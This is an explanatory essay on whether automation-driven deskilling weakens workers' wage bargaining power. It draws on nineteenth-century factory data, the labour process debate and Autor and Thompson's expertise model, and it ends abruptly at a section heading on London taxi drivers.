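# Deskilling under automation as evidence for how human bargaining power erodes

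## What deskilling and bargaining power mean

Deskilling is a fall in the skill that a job requires. It happens when an employer removes tasks from the job, simplifies them or splits them among several people, often with the help of a machine. Economists and sociologists have long connected deskilling to power at work. Their argument is roughly that when automation lowers the skill a job needs, people with less training can do it, so the workers who hold those jobs become easier to replace. Workers who are easy to replace have little to threaten their employer with when they ask for more money, shorter hours or a say in how the work gets done.

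Harry Braverman gave the deskilling argument its best-known form in 1974. As *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) summarizes his account, managers keep planning for themselves and leave workers only the execution. Some people now make a similar but broader claim about AI, that if machines took over cognitive work across the economy, most people would lose their economic influence and perhaps their political influence too.

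The argument is plausible, but each step in it can fail. Deskilling and the loss of bargaining power can each happen without the other.

### Jobs, people and workforces

Writers use the word "deskilling" for several different changes, which can have quite different effects on pay.

In the strict sense, a workshop deskills the shoemaker's job when it splits up work once done by one person, so that one worker cuts the leather and another runs the stitching machine. This changes the job regardless of who holds it. The old shoemaker can still make a whole shoe, but the workshop no longer pays for that ability.

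Skill atrophy is a person's loss of an ability through lack of practice. An airline pilot who leaves most of each flight to the autopilot may get worse at flying by hand, even if the formal requirements of the job never change.

A workforce can also become less skilled on average because its mix of jobs shifts. *Human capital formation from occupations* classifies the job titles of more than 30,000 English male workers between 1550 and 1850 by skill. The unskilled share rose from 20 percent in the late sixteenth century to nearly 40 percent in the early nineteenth, mainly because the share of semi-skilled manual workers fell. But job titles cannot show whether any particular job got simpler. The National Research Council's *The Changing Nature of Work* (1999) likewise notes that blue-collar workers fell from 40 percent of the US labor force in 1950 to about 25 percent in 1996, but that such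 counts reveal little about how the work changed within each category. Findings can also depend on the method. Spenner (1983), in *Deciphering Prometheus*, found that studies of the whole economy suggested little net change in skill, while case studies of particular sectors found volatile changes in both directions.

Displacement is the loss of tasks or jobs to a machine. It can happen without deskilling the work that remains. A call center that gives routine questions to a chatbot needs fewer people, but those who stay may get only the complicated questions, and their job then takes more skill than before.

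Different aspects of skill can change separately within one job. The National Research Council describes work along four dimensions: the worker's discretion, the range of tasks, the amount of thinking required, and how much the job depends on dealing with other people. Routing software, for example, can reduce a delivery driver's discretion without making customers any easier to deal with. Skill must also be both necessary and scarce to earn a premium, and economists who study expertise use the word "expertise" for skill that meets both conditions.

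### A simple wage bargain

Bargaining power is the ability to win better terms because refusing to agree would cost the other side something. A little algebra makes this precise. Suppose a worker's output is worth *p* to the employer. If the two fail to agree, the employer falls back on something worth *r*, such as the profit from hiring somebody else. The worker falls back on *b*, which might be another job or unemployment benefits. Economists call these fallbacks outside options. Together the two sides have *p* if they agree and only *r* + *b* if they don't, so agreement creates a surplus of *p* − *r* − *b*. The worker gets the fallback plus a share *s* of that surplus:

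**wage = b + s(p − r − b)**

Economists call this a Nash bargain, and *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, 2020) sets out a version of it as the standard model of wage bargaining. Many employers do bargain this way. *Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market* (Caldwell, Haegele and Heining, 2026) surveyed 772 German firms and found that most were willing to negotiate pay with individual workers.

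For example, if output is worth 100, the employer's fallback is 20 and the worker's fallback is 40, the surplus is 40. If they split it evenly, the worker gets 20 on top of the fallback of 40, for a wage of 60. That extra 20 is the worker's rent, the part of a wage above what the worker could get elsewhere.

| Situation | p | r | b | s | Wage | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 60 | 20 |
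| Replacements become easy to find | 100 | 40 | 40 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 |
| Replacements are easy to find and the worker's other options get worse | 100 | 40 | 20 | 0.5 | 40 | 20 |
| Starting point, but the worker gets a smaller share | 100 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 50 | 10 |
| Replacements are easy to find, but a machine raises output | 120 | 40 | 40 | 0.5 | 60 | 20 |

Two of these situations end in a wage of 50. In one, the employer can easily find somebody else. In the other, only the division of the surplus between the two sides has changed, perhaps because a union collapsed. Nobody could tell from the wage alone which had happened. The bottom row poses a different problem for the deskilling argument. The worker there is easier to replace than at the start but still earns 60, because the machine has made the work more valuable, though the employer keeps the whole gain in output.

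Economists often use "bargaining power" to mean only *s*, but the everyday meaning also includes *r*. At the starting point, a refusal costs the employer 20, because profit drops from 40 to the fallback of 20. Once replacements are easy to find, a refusal costs only 10. A credible option to automate the job can have the same effect, even if the employer never buys the machine.

An even split overstates the worker's share. Jäger and colleagues put *s* at about 0.1, based on studies of how much of a firm's gains reach its employees. With that share, the rise in *r* would lower the wage only from 44 to 42, and nearly all of the worker's pay would depend on *b*. But when they tested the effect of *b* using four reforms of unemployment benefits in Austria, an extra dollar of benefits raised wages by less than one cent, while the model predicted 24 to 48 cents. Perhaps employed people compare their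 pay with the next job offer and hardly think about unemployment, or perhaps the real threat in a negotiation is to delay agreement rather than to break off talks. Either way, the formula is more useful for separating the causes of a wage change than for predicting its size.

*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) provides more direct evidence that the employer's fallback matters. It compares some 34,000 small German firms in which a worker died unexpectedly with similar firms in which nobody did. The remaining workers' earnings rose by about 0.6 percent in the following year, which should not happen if a firm could hire an equally good replacement at no cost. The raises went mainly to people in the same occupation as the dead colleague, and they were larger where few outsiders had that occupation's skills. The three economists estimate from these responses that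 replacing a worker costs between 65 and 278 percent of a year's salary, whereas surveys of hiring and training costs usually give about one month's pay. A machine that lets a newcomer reach full speed in a week would reduce that cost, which would weaken the incumbent's leverage.

Workers have leverage when they are both necessary and slow to replace, which is not quite the same as being skilled. Bloesch, Larsen and Taska (2022), in *Which Workers Earn More at Productive Firms?*, imagine a restaurant with one cook and one waiter. It can sell nothing if either is missing. A new waiter can start right away, but even an experienced cook needs time to learn the recipes, so only the cook can disrupt the business by leaving. If the restaurant becomes popular and raises its prices, the owner has a reason to raise the cook's pay but can keep paying the waiter the going rate.

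Danish data fit this account. When a firm became permanently 10 percent more productive, its managers' pay rose by about 1.4 percent, and the pay of its office, sales and low-wage service staff rose by about 0.4 percent. Pay responded more in occupations whose tasks differed a lot from those of other jobs in the same firm, but not in occupations with a higher average level of education. So a machine could remove much of the skill from the cook's job without reducing the cook's bargaining power, as long as a new cook still took months to train.

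### Lower pay without any bargaining

Wages can also fall where nobody had any leverage. For example, the going wage might be 60 in a fully competitive labor market, with many employers, many identical workers and no switching costs. A worker who leaves can get 60 from another employer, so *b* is 60. An employer who loses the worker can hire another at 60 and keep the remaining 40, so *r* is 40. The surplus is 100 − 40 − 60, which is zero, so the worker's share of it doesn't affect the wage.

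Then a machine makes the job so simple that thousands of new people can do it, and the going wage drops to 45. Now *b* is 45, *r* is 55 and the surplus is still zero. The worker has lost a quarter of their pay because the market value of the work fell. They have lost no bargaining power, because their refusal would have cost the employer nothing before the machine arrived and would cost nothing now.

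*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. In its model, firms bid for workers with different capabilities and can rent AI systems instead. Hiring a worker whose capabilities exactly match the AI's saves a firm the cost of renting one AI system, so no firm will bid more than that. People who are better than the AI at something can earn more, even if they are worse at something else. In one simulation in which AI improves, people who are good at coordinating keep their jobs and move into teams of AI workers, while people whose strength is production leave employment. Wages fall for both groups, and the model produces this result without weakening anyone's bargaining position.

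Most labor markets have some friction, as the German deaths show, so automation can lower both a worker's market value and their leverage. But a pay cut alone is poor evidence about leverage.

### Signs of lost leverage

A shrinking rent is better evidence. Stansbury and Summers, in *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity* (2020), estimated American workers' rents from the extra pay that workers in unions, large firms or high-paying industries get compared with similar workers elsewhere. They found that these rents fell from 12 percent of the net value that nonfinancial corporations produced in the early 1980s to 6 percent in the 2010s. However, a worker with poor alternatives can have a sizeable rent even when their wage is low. In the table above, when the worker's other options get worse, pay falls to 40 but the rent goes back up to 20.

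Another sign is that differences in pay between firms or industries no longer follow differences in productivity. In a competitive market, a firm's success should not affect what it pays, so when workers at successful firms earn more, they are probably getting a share of the rents. Stansbury and Summers found that this link between success and pay had weakened in American manufacturing since the 1960s. The comparison has to be between firms or industries because pay and productivity can rise together across a whole economy whether workers have a lot of leverage or none. Stansbury and Summers found that the two still rose nearly one for one across the American economy.

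Quits are harder to interpret, because a drop in quits points to lost leverage only if pay is stagnating too. When fewer workers leave for better jobs, workers probably have fewer outside offers to bargain with, but people also stay when they are doing well. In the German firms where a worker had died, the remaining workers got raises and became more likely to stay.

Workers' contracts can weaken while their hourly wage stays the same, for example when a new agreement drops limits on hours or a company moves its staff to a subcontractor. Stansbury and Summers note that a franchise's parent company often dictates some of the staff's terms of employment, yet those workers have no legal right to bargain with it collectively.

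A strike is the closest thing to a direct test of bargaining power, because workers actually carry out their refusal to work. Massenkoff and Wilmers (2024), in *Economic Outcomes of Strikers in an Era of Weak Unions*, found that American strikers gained 5 to 10 percent in wages before the 1980s and, on average, nothing afterwards. The number of workers striking fell by 90 percent between 1970 and 2000. Those who still went on strike may have been in unusual trouble, so the comparison is imperfect, but the results are hard to explain if workers' bargaining power had not declined.

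Workers can lose bargaining power without any deskilling. Stansbury and Summers attribute most of the decline in American workers' bargaining power to weaker labor law, a lower real minimum wage and pressure from shareholders to cut labor costs. They argue this partly because union membership shrank at similar rates in industries with very different exposure to new technology. Attributing a loss of bargaining power to a machine requires evidence that it made those particular workers easier to replace.

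### Power at work and in politics

In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, Wright (2000) distinguishes two kinds of workers' power. Structural power comes simply from workers' place in the economic system. Associational power comes from organizing, above all in unions and parties.

Silver's *Forces of Labor* (2003) further divides structural power into marketplace power and workplace power. Marketplace power comes from having scarce skills, from low unemployment or from being able to live without a wage. Workplace power comes from being able to stop production. This distinction is a serious problem for the claim that deskilling simply weakens workers. The assembly line destroyed much of workers' marketplace power, because it made industrial work simpler and let employers hire people with little or no factory experience. But it also let a few workers at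 the right spot halt a whole plant, and a strike at one parts factory could halt a whole corporation. American workers unionized the mass-production industries in the 1930s, although observers at the time had expected mass production to end the labor movement.

Wages also depend on whether workers are organized. An employer who can easily replace one deskilled worker may be unable to replace all of them at once. If a union can call a strike of the whole workforce and reduce the employer's fallback from 40 to zero, the wage in the example rises from 50 to 70, which is more than the worker earned before the job became easy to fill.

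Political power is the ability to get the state to act in one's interest. It overlaps with associational power, since parties are one of its main instruments, but Wright treats conflicts over state policy as separate from conflicts in the labor market or inside the firm. Workers with little power at work can still win a minimum wage through elections. Sometimes power at work and political power rise together. Silver argues that workers gained leverage over their governments in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries because states at war needed them in the factories and at the front. Governments responded by expanding workers' rights.

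Like earlier machines, AI gives employers another fallback and can make a novice good enough to compete with an expert. Its effect on workers' own fallbacks could be new. Someone pushed out of one trade by a machine could look for work in another, but if AI replaced cognitive labor everywhere, the other trades would be shrinking too. No historical case has that scale, but the cases can still show how often a loss of skill led to a loss of leverage, and what protected the workers who kept their leverage.

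## Whether machines made work less skilled

The claim that machines deskill work developed over about 140 years. Early versions concerned both machines and how employers divide up work, and most of the later disagreement is over which matters more.

### From Babbage to Braverman

Adam Smith explained that splitting up a job makes workers faster because they get more practice, lose less time switching tasks, and think of machines to help them. In *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832), the English mathematician Charles Babbage pointed out that it also saves money in a way Smith had missed, because the employer can pay for exactly as much skill as each step needs.

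For example, a chair might take ten hours to make. Cutting the joints takes two of those hours and requires a trained joiner, who earns $40 an hour. Sanding and painting take the other eight, and someone with a week's training could do them for $15 an hour. If the joiner makes the whole chair, the labor costs $400. If the joiner only cuts the joints, the labor costs 2 × $40 + 8 × $15 = $200, even though nobody works faster and no machine is used.

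A workshop that used to employ five joiners can now make the same number of chairs with one joiner and four helpers. The joints are still as hard to cut, so the remaining joiner needs as much skill as before. That joiner may even gain leverage, because the helpers would soon have no chairs to sand if the joiner stopped working. But unless the workshop sells more chairs, the other four joiners lose their jobs.

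Babbage's example was pin-making, in which ten men, women and children earned from 4½ pence to 6 shillings a day. He calculated that a man skilled enough for every step would have made the pins at nearly four times the labor cost, even if he worked as fast. Babbage also expected wages to fall in a trade that people could learn quickly, because more parents would put their children into it. He thought the principle applied to mental labor too. When the French government wanted an enormous set of mathematical tables, a few mathematicians chose the formulas, and people who only had to add and subtract did most of the calculating.

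Babbage's workshop still needs people who are good with tools, but Marx argued in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that machinery removes much of that need too. Once a machine holds the tool, the skill of handling it passes to the machine. The machinery also sets the pace, so a mill can swap one worker for another without stopping, and young people learn the work quickly. Marx quotes mill owners reminding their workers during disputes that a common laborer could learn the job in six months, evidently because they thought this would affect who won. He noticed the mechanics and engineers who kept the machines running but considered them too few to matter. He may have been less sure elsewhere. Adler reports in *Marx, Machines, and Skill* that an earlier analyst found two accounts in Marx's work, one based partly on deskilling and one more complex.

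The American engineer Frederick Taylor wanted managers to take over what workers knew, which requires no machine. Taylor (1911), in *Principles of Scientific Management*, observed that a large factory might contain twenty or thirty trades, each of which passed on its methods by word of mouth. The managers knew less about the work than the workers did, so they had to coax people into working well. Taylor called this traditional knowledge the main asset of every tradesman, and he thought a worker who discovered a better method would almost inevitably keep it secret. He wanted managers to collect the knowledge, turn it into rules, plan every task at least a day ahead and give each worker written instructions.

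A worker with secret knowledge is expensive to replace, and writing that knowledge down gives the employer a better alternative if wage bargaining fails. Taylor nevertheless proposed no pay cuts, and offered 30 to 100 percent extra to workers who completed their task as instructed and on time. By his own account, a man loading iron at Bethlehem Steel nearly quadrupled his output, from 12½ tons a day to 47, while his pay rose 61 percent, from $1.15 a day to $1.85. Carrying iron already took little skill, so Taylor's most famous example shows control over pace and method, but hardly any deskilling.

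Braverman (1974), in *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, treated Taylor's program as the basic logic of capitalist management. An employer buys workers' time, but workers who understand the job better than their managers do can largely decide how to do it and how fast. Managers therefore move the planning into an office, which Braverman calls separating conception from execution. They can then split the remaining work among lower-paid workers, as Babbage recommended, and buy machines that follow the office's instructions, such as numerically controlled machine tools. Braverman thought the same thing was happening to clerks. The Next Layer's review of the book quotes him describing hand and brain as becoming "divided and hostile", with the thinking confined to ever smaller groups in or near management.

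In Babbage's account, employers split up jobs to save money. Braverman adds a second motive, control, which might lead an employer to split up a job even if doing so saved nothing immediately. In practice the two motives usually lead to the same decisions, which makes them difficult to tell apart.

### The labor process debate

Sociologists argued about Braverman's book for years in what they call the labor process debate. Some critics accused him of romanticizing craft work, but Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that in his introduction he had already denied wanting to bring back the old crafts. Still, the skilled artisan is an unusual starting point, because few Americans had an industrial craft to lose. Katz and Margo (2014), in *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, estimate that skilled manual workers made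 up only 12 percent of the American labor force in 1850, in a count that includes enslaved people, while farm laborers made up 29 percent. Even in manufacturing, well over half the workers were already machine operatives or unskilled.

Skill is also hard to measure. Babbage used daily earnings, but many of his low-paid pin workers were women and children, who earned little in almost any trade. Job titles have a similar problem. The sociologist Paul Attewell, in *What Is Skill?* (1990), reviewed several rival ideas of skill. According to one, people overlook the skill in any activity common enough to seem routine. According to another, an occupation counts as skilled partly because its members restricted entry to it. This makes it harder to use deskilling to explain lost leverage, because if a strong union can get a job classified as skilled, the job may lose that classification because the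 union collapsed, even if the work hasn't changed.

Other critics doubted that managers want as much control as Braverman supposed. Michael Burawoy, who worked as a machine operator in a Chicago engine factory in the 1970s, described the work in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979). The operators made a game of beating their piece-rate targets. They worked hard at it, invented shortcuts, and resented anyone who slowed them down. Managers tolerated much of this because the game got them the effort they wanted. A manager who dictated every movement would have had to get that effort some other way. So employers have a reason to leave workers some discretion, even when they could remove it.

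Burawoy studied one factory, though, and Braverman's supporters could name others where managers did tighten control. Case studies alone were unlikely to settle how common deskilling was or whether machines caused it. Settling those questions takes many comparisons of the same work done with and without machines.

### The Hand and Machine Labor study

The US Department of Labor had collected almost exactly such comparisons in the 1890s. Congress wanted to know how machinery affected the productivity of labor, so the department's agents documented how 672 specific products were made, such as 100 pairs of men's medium-grade lace shoes with single soles. For each product, they visited factories with the most modern machinery and listed every operation, the job title of the worker who did it, and how long it took. Then they did the same for the old hand methods. About a quarter of the hand workshops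 were still operating. For the rest, the agents tracked down employers and workers who had once made the product by hand, in one case as early as 1813. The department published the results in 1899, along with a key that matched each hand operation to its machine equivalent.

In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode digitized these tables and used them to test the deskilling argument. After exclusions, including any product whose hand method already used water or steam power, they had 4,398 matched operations from 550 manufactured products. They sorted 1,703 job titles into four skill levels using census classifications and counted an operation as deskilled if less-skilled workers did a larger share of it in the factory than in the workshop.

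By this measure, 36 percent of the operations were deskilled. Skilled manual workers did 43 percent of the operations in hand production but only 12 percent in the factories. Usually, an operative took over the whole step that an artisan used to do. Factories rarely used more skilled labor for the same step.

These figures probably overstate deskilling in manufacturing as a whole, because the agents deliberately compared the most advanced factories with the most old-fashioned workshops. The comparison also leaves out operations that existed only in the factory, and nearly all office work, so it misses many of the skilled jobs that factories created. Classifying skill by job title inflates the figures further. A shoemaker who worked alone counts as skilled in every operation, including the easy ones. If a factory gave one of those easy steps to an operative, the step counts as deskilled even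 though it was never difficult. The measure therefore largely reflects Babbage's saving, in which employers avoid paying skilled wages for easy steps.

The three economists next had to work out how much of the deskilling came from powered machinery. Comparing powered with unpowered operations could mislead, because factory owners chose which operations to mechanize, and their reasons may have been connected to the skill involved. The economists needed a reason for mechanization that did not depend on the owners' choices.

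In place of actual power use, the economists used whether an operation could have been mechanized, a kind of substitute called an instrumental variable. The 1899 tables describe each operation with a word such as "cutting" or "overseeing". An expert in the history of technology, who saw only a list of these words, sorted them by whether anybody in the nineteenth century could have built a machine to do the work. The expert classed cutting, sewing and stitching as feasible, but not overseeing, finishing or marking. Feasible operations were about 31 percentage points more likely to use power, other things equal. The economists could then ask whether, within the same product, the operations that owners could mechanize were also the ones that lost their skilled workers.

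They estimated that powered machinery made an operation about 10 percentage points more likely to be deskilled. About 55 percent of the factory operations used power, so machinery's share of the deskilling is

**0.101 × 0.553 / 0.357 ≈ 16 percent**

The simple comparison without the verbs gives 7 percent. In a June 2023 working paper, Atack and colleagues had put the range at 7 to 15 percent. These estimates are uncertain, but even at the top of the 95 percent confidence interval, machinery would account for only about 27 percent.

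The verb method may overstate the effect of machinery. Cutting and stitching are repetitive, so employers might have found it easy to give these tasks to less-trained people even without machines. If so, the share due to machinery is even smaller than the method's estimate.

Nearly half of the operations in these modern factories used no steam or water power. In those operations, the share done by skilled manual workers still fell from 42 percent to 18 percent. It fell further in the powered ones, from 44 percent to 8 percent, but something other than steam or water power clearly contributed to the decline in both.

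Atack and colleagues think the deskilling came mainly from the division of labor. The average worker performed about half of the operations that went into a product in the hand workshops, but only 9 percent in the factories. In an analysis that also included the size of the production run and a few other factors, this difference accounted for 46 percent of the deskilling, the size of the production run for 17 percent, and machinery for 8 percent. They do not claim that the figures for division of labor and size are causal, since they had no equivalent of the verbs for either. They think the change happened because canals and railroads opened up larger markets. A workshop that sells a few dozen pairs of shoes a year has too little work for a full-time heel trimmer, but a factory that ships shoes across the country has enough.

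Katz and Margo found something similar in the manufacturing censuses. In 1880, the unskilled share of workers was about 13 percentage points higher in plants with steam engines than in plants that used neither steam nor water power. The difference almost disappeared when they compared plants with the same number of workers.

The full effect of machinery could be larger than the 16 percent, which is only the direct effect of putting power into a particular operation. Steam power raised productivity more in large plants than in small ones, which gave owners a reason to build larger plants. If a steam engine led an owner to hire 200 people and split up their work, the engine also contributed to the deskilling of operations it didn't power, an indirect effect that neither analysis can measure.

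The results count against Marx more than against Braverman. Marx thought machines absorbed workers' skill, but this seems to account for a fairly small part of the deskilling. Braverman thought managers broke skilled work apart, and they did. But large markets and cheap labor would explain that even if managers had no desire for control, and tables of job titles don't show their motives. Other evidence occasionally does. Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada, in *People and Machines*, cite earlier research on canning, where manufacturers developed machines partly to undercut skilled workers' wages and bargaining power.

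### Machines that needed skilled workers

Even within manufacturing, deskilling was only half of what happened. Katz and Margo used census records to estimate how the mix of jobs changed between 1850 and 1910:

| Percent of workers | Manufacturing, 1850 | Manufacturing, 1910 | Whole economy, 1850 | Whole economy, 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar | 3 | 12 | 7 | 20 |
| Skilled manual | 39 | 23 | 12 | 12 |
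| Operatives, laborers and service workers | 58 | 65 | 29 | 38 |
| Farmers and farm supervisors | – | – | 24 | 17 |
| Farm laborers | – | – | 29 | 14 |

Artisans' share of manufacturing jobs fell, but factories also hired many more managers, clerks and salespeople. Katz and Margo call this hollowing out, because the middle of the skill range shrank while both ends grew. In the economy as a whole, artisans' share held steady, partly because growing cities needed builders, and the share of low-skill workers, including farm laborers, fell from 57.5 to 51.8 percent. Work across the country was becoming more skilled on average, although looking only at factories would have suggested widespread deskilling.

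The claim that machines made work less skilled depends on classing operatives as less skilled than artisans and no more skilled than farmhands. Katz and Margo follow this convention but admit that operatives had skills, which they learned faster than an apprentice learned a craft.

Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argued in 1998 that American manufacturing passed through three stages, and Katz and Margo build on their account. In the artisan's shop, skilled people made the product. In the steam-powered factory, skilled people installed and maintained the machines, while many less-skilled people ran them, fed them and carried materials between them. Around the end of the century, factories began to adopt electricity and continuous processing, in which materials flow through the plant with little handling. This eliminated many carrying jobs. More of the remaining workers looked after complicated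 equipment, and employers began to want more schooling even for manual jobs.

Lafortune and colleagues tested for this reversal across American counties from 1860 to 1930. Where the workforce becomes more skilled, manufacturers should use less capital per dollar of output if machines work best alongside less-skilled people, and more if machines require skilled people. Because skilled workers also move to places where industry is already growing, the economists used immigration to predict changes in skill. Newcomers tended to settle near people from their own country, so earlier settlement patterns could predict how later arrivals would change a county's literacy rate, which was the study's measure of skill.

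Until about 1890, a more literate workforce led manufacturers to use less capital per dollar of output, and afterwards it led them to use more. The estimates are noisy, and within individual industries the reversal is clear only when the early period runs to 1890 rather than 1880. Literacy is also a crude measure of skill. About 85 percent of manufacturing workers could read and write, so the measure doesn't distinguish a master shoemaker from a literate teenager who tends a stitching machine. The finding is about basic education and is compatible with a continuing loss of craft skill. Atack and colleagues cite research by Rowena Gray showing that electrification reduced the demand for manufacturing jobs that relied on manual dexterity.

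Although the newer machines favored educated workers, they also limited how much immigration lowered the relative wages of the least skilled. Lafortune and colleagues lacked the data to measure this effect directly, so they simulated the arrival of illiterate immigrants after 1897. In the simulation, illiterate workers' wages fell relative to literate workers' by at most 7 percent with the newer technology, compared with as much as 35 percent with the older technology. The newer machines could stand in for less-skilled labor, so where such labor was plentiful, manufacturers invested less in machines and hired people instead.

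In England, steam seems to have raised the demand for skill from the start. Alexandra de Pleijt, Alessandro Nuvolari and Jacob Weisdorf (2020) compared English counties by the number of steam engines installed by 1800 and found that counties with more engines had a larger share of skilled workers. To check that the engines were the cause, they used the location of coal-bearing rock, which made steam cheap in some counties for reasons unrelated to their workers. Building and repairing engines took mechanics, and the industries that grew up around them needed other trades. Yet literacy and school enrollment were lower in the same counties, so workers there were apparently learning more on the job and less at school.

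The long growth of England's unskilled workforce must therefore have had other causes too, and much of it came before steam engines were common.

This weakens the first step in the argument that automation erodes bargaining power, the claim that machines make work less skilled. Nineteenth-century employers did replace artisans with less trained workers, but they did much of it by reorganizing work, and some later machines increased the demand for skill. A new machine is therefore poor evidence that a job has been deskilled. It matters more whether the employer uses the machine to split the job up, and whether a newcomer can then learn it quickly. New skilled jobs also do not necessarily protect the people who held the old ones, since a shoemaker who lost his trade in 1880 was unlikely to benefit from a factory's need for a bookkeeper.

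## When easier work lets more people compete for it

When a machine takes over the part of a job that was hard to learn, people who lacked that skill can compete for the job, and pay is likely to fall. This is the simplest way for deskilling to hurt workers. It can happen even if employers don't want more control and nobody bargains.

But machines also take over the easy parts of jobs, and that can have the opposite effect.

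### Expert and inexpert tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, begin by comparing how computers changed two office jobs. Accounting clerks used to spend much of their time recording transactions and reconciling bank statements. Inventory clerks checked stock against specifications, compiled inventories and calculated prices. Computers took over many of these tasks in both jobs. Accounting clerks still had to solve problems that required training, but inventory clerks were left mostly with counting, stocking and weighing things, which almost anyone can do.

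| United States | 1980 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, number | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Accounting clerks, hourly pay after inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks, number | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |
| Inventory clerks, hourly pay after inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The number of inventory clerk jobs rose while pay fell, which suggests that more people had become able to do the work. If companies had simply wanted more clerks, pay should have risen too.

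Autor and Thompson explain this with a model that makes two main assumptions. The first is that tasks can be ranked by the expertise they require, on a scale from 0 to 1. A worker with expertise of 0.6 can do every task up to 0.6 and none above it. The second is that each worker has to do all the tasks in a job that machines don't do, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter. Every job also includes some generic tasks, such as greeting customers, which anyone can do and which machines in the model never take over.

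For example, suppose that the hardest task is 0.3 for an inventory clerk and 0.7 for an accounting clerk, and that machines can do everything up to 0.2. The model spreads workers evenly along the scale, so 70 percent of them could be inventory clerks and 30 percent could be accounting clerks. Then the machines improve to 0.4. Inventory work now consists only of generic tasks, so everyone qualifies, and the pay drops to what any unskilled job pays. Accounting work still includes tasks between 0.4 and 0.7, so only 30 percent of workers qualify, as before. They get more done because the machines handle more of the easier tasks, and their pay rises. (This requires machines that are productive enough, and customers who buy a lot more when the service gets cheaper. The model assumes both.)

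If the machines keep improving, the accounting clerks' pay keeps rising until the machines reach 0.7, then suddenly drops to the unskilled wage too. So when automation raises a job's pay, the pay may not stay high. The real drop would probably be more gradual, because the model treats everyone who can do a job's hardest task as equally good at the job.

People who could not compete for the work before may gain. In the model, the unskilled wage rises as automation advances. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) repeats the related argument that AI could reduce inequality by letting less-skilled people do work that used to require more skill. Its example is driving for Uber with satellite navigation.

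Nobody in the model has bargaining power, because many firms compete for each kind of worker. The inventory clerk's pay falls only because the market price of the work has fallen, as in the earlier example where the going wage dropped from 60 to 45.

### Measuring expertise with rare words

To test the model on more than two jobs, Autor and Thompson used the words in official job descriptions to estimate how much expertise each task requires. Specialists usually have their own words for things they discuss often, so a task description full of rare words from one subject probably describes expert work. "Elasticity", which is rare and turns up mostly in economics, is a stronger sign of expertise than "pernicious", which is also rare but could turn up in a novel or a medical textbook. They took the word frequencies from a guide to American school and college reading, and adjusted the scores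 of some words using a list of words that fourth-graders know.

The economists then compared the government's 1977 and 2018 job descriptions for 303 occupations. They used a language model to match tasks by meaning, because the two sets usually describe the same task in different words. They counted a 1977 task as removed if no 2018 task was close to it. File clerks, for instance, no longer operated a keypunch. The tasks that file clerks lost were easier than their average task, so losing them raised the occupation's expertise score by 0.23 standard deviations.

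The measure is crude but predicts pay. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 18 percent more in 1980 and about 36 percent more in 2018 (16 and 31 log points). Some of the scores are odd, such as dental assistants scoring higher than computer scientists. Among managers, the jobs with higher scores paid less, apparently because descriptions of executive work use vague phrases like "improve efficiency".

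### What happened to pay and jobs

Over a decade, an increase of 0.1 standard deviations in the expertise an occupation required was associated with about 2 percent higher pay and 5 percent fewer jobs, relative to other occupations. A decrease was associated with lower pay and more jobs.

The number of tasks mattered separately. When an occupation gained 10 percent more tasks of the same average difficulty, pay rose by about 3 percent and employment by about 14 percent. Economists would expect this if extra tasks increase the demand for workers, while harder tasks reduce the supply of qualified workers.

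These are only correlations, and an employer might simplify a job because its pay was already falling. Autor and Thompson therefore looked at routine tasks, which follow explicit rules and are easy to program. About two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared between 1977 and 2018 were routine, compared with about one-sixth of the new ones. Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's average expertise would have changed if it had lost all its 1977 routine tasks. Later events can't have influenced this prediction, since it uses only the 1977 descriptions.

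Relative pay fell in occupations where the calculation predicted a loss of expertise and rose where it predicted a gain. This helps explain the old puzzle of why pay in routine occupations did not consistently fall when computers eliminated many routine jobs. The comparison controls for twelve broad groups of occupations, but it cannot rule out that occupations whose routine tasks were the hard ones suffered more from something else, such as foreign competition or the decline of unions.

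The evidence on employment is weaker. In the full sample, the predicted change in expertise had almost no relationship with the number of jobs. A clear relationship appears only when Autor and Thompson leave out four occupations that shrank sharply: telephone operators, lathe and milling machine operatives, and two groups of textile and office machine operators. The model assumes that every job has some work left that only people can do, but a telephone exchange can run without operators. Leaving these occupations out is a reasonable way to test the mechanism, but the prediction of lower pay and more jobs applies only where some of the work remains for people.

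The accounting clerks don't fit the formal model perfectly either. In the model, the number of people in a job that still requires expertise stays the same while other jobs grow, but nearly a third of accounting clerks' jobs disappeared. The remaining clerks earned more, which didn't much help those who were laid off. Perhaps companies need only so much bookkeeping, however cheap it gets, and Autor and Thompson accept this as a plausible alternative explanation.

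Changes in expertise alone account for only about 4 percent of the differences in pay growth between occupations, so most changes in pay must also have had other causes. The two economists call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive".

Even where average pay fell after deskilling, existing workers may not have taken a pay cut. If ten clerks who earn $14 an hour are joined by ten new ones who earn $11, the average drops to $12.50. Only a fall in existing workers' pay could reflect lost bargaining power. Autor and Thompson found signs that both the mix of workers and the pay of existing workers had changed, but their estimates were too imprecise to separate the two.

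Real labor markets have more friction than the model, so inventory clerks may also have lost some leverage. Averages for whole occupations can't show how much. That would take data on individual firms, which could show, for example, whether inventory clerks at successful companies used to earn more than those elsewhere and then lost that premium.

Changing jobs is also harder than the model implies. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) criticizes task models in general for assuming that displaced workers move smoothly into other work. That assumption is especially doubtful for people who spent years learning a skill that has no use outside their trade.

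### London taxi drivers

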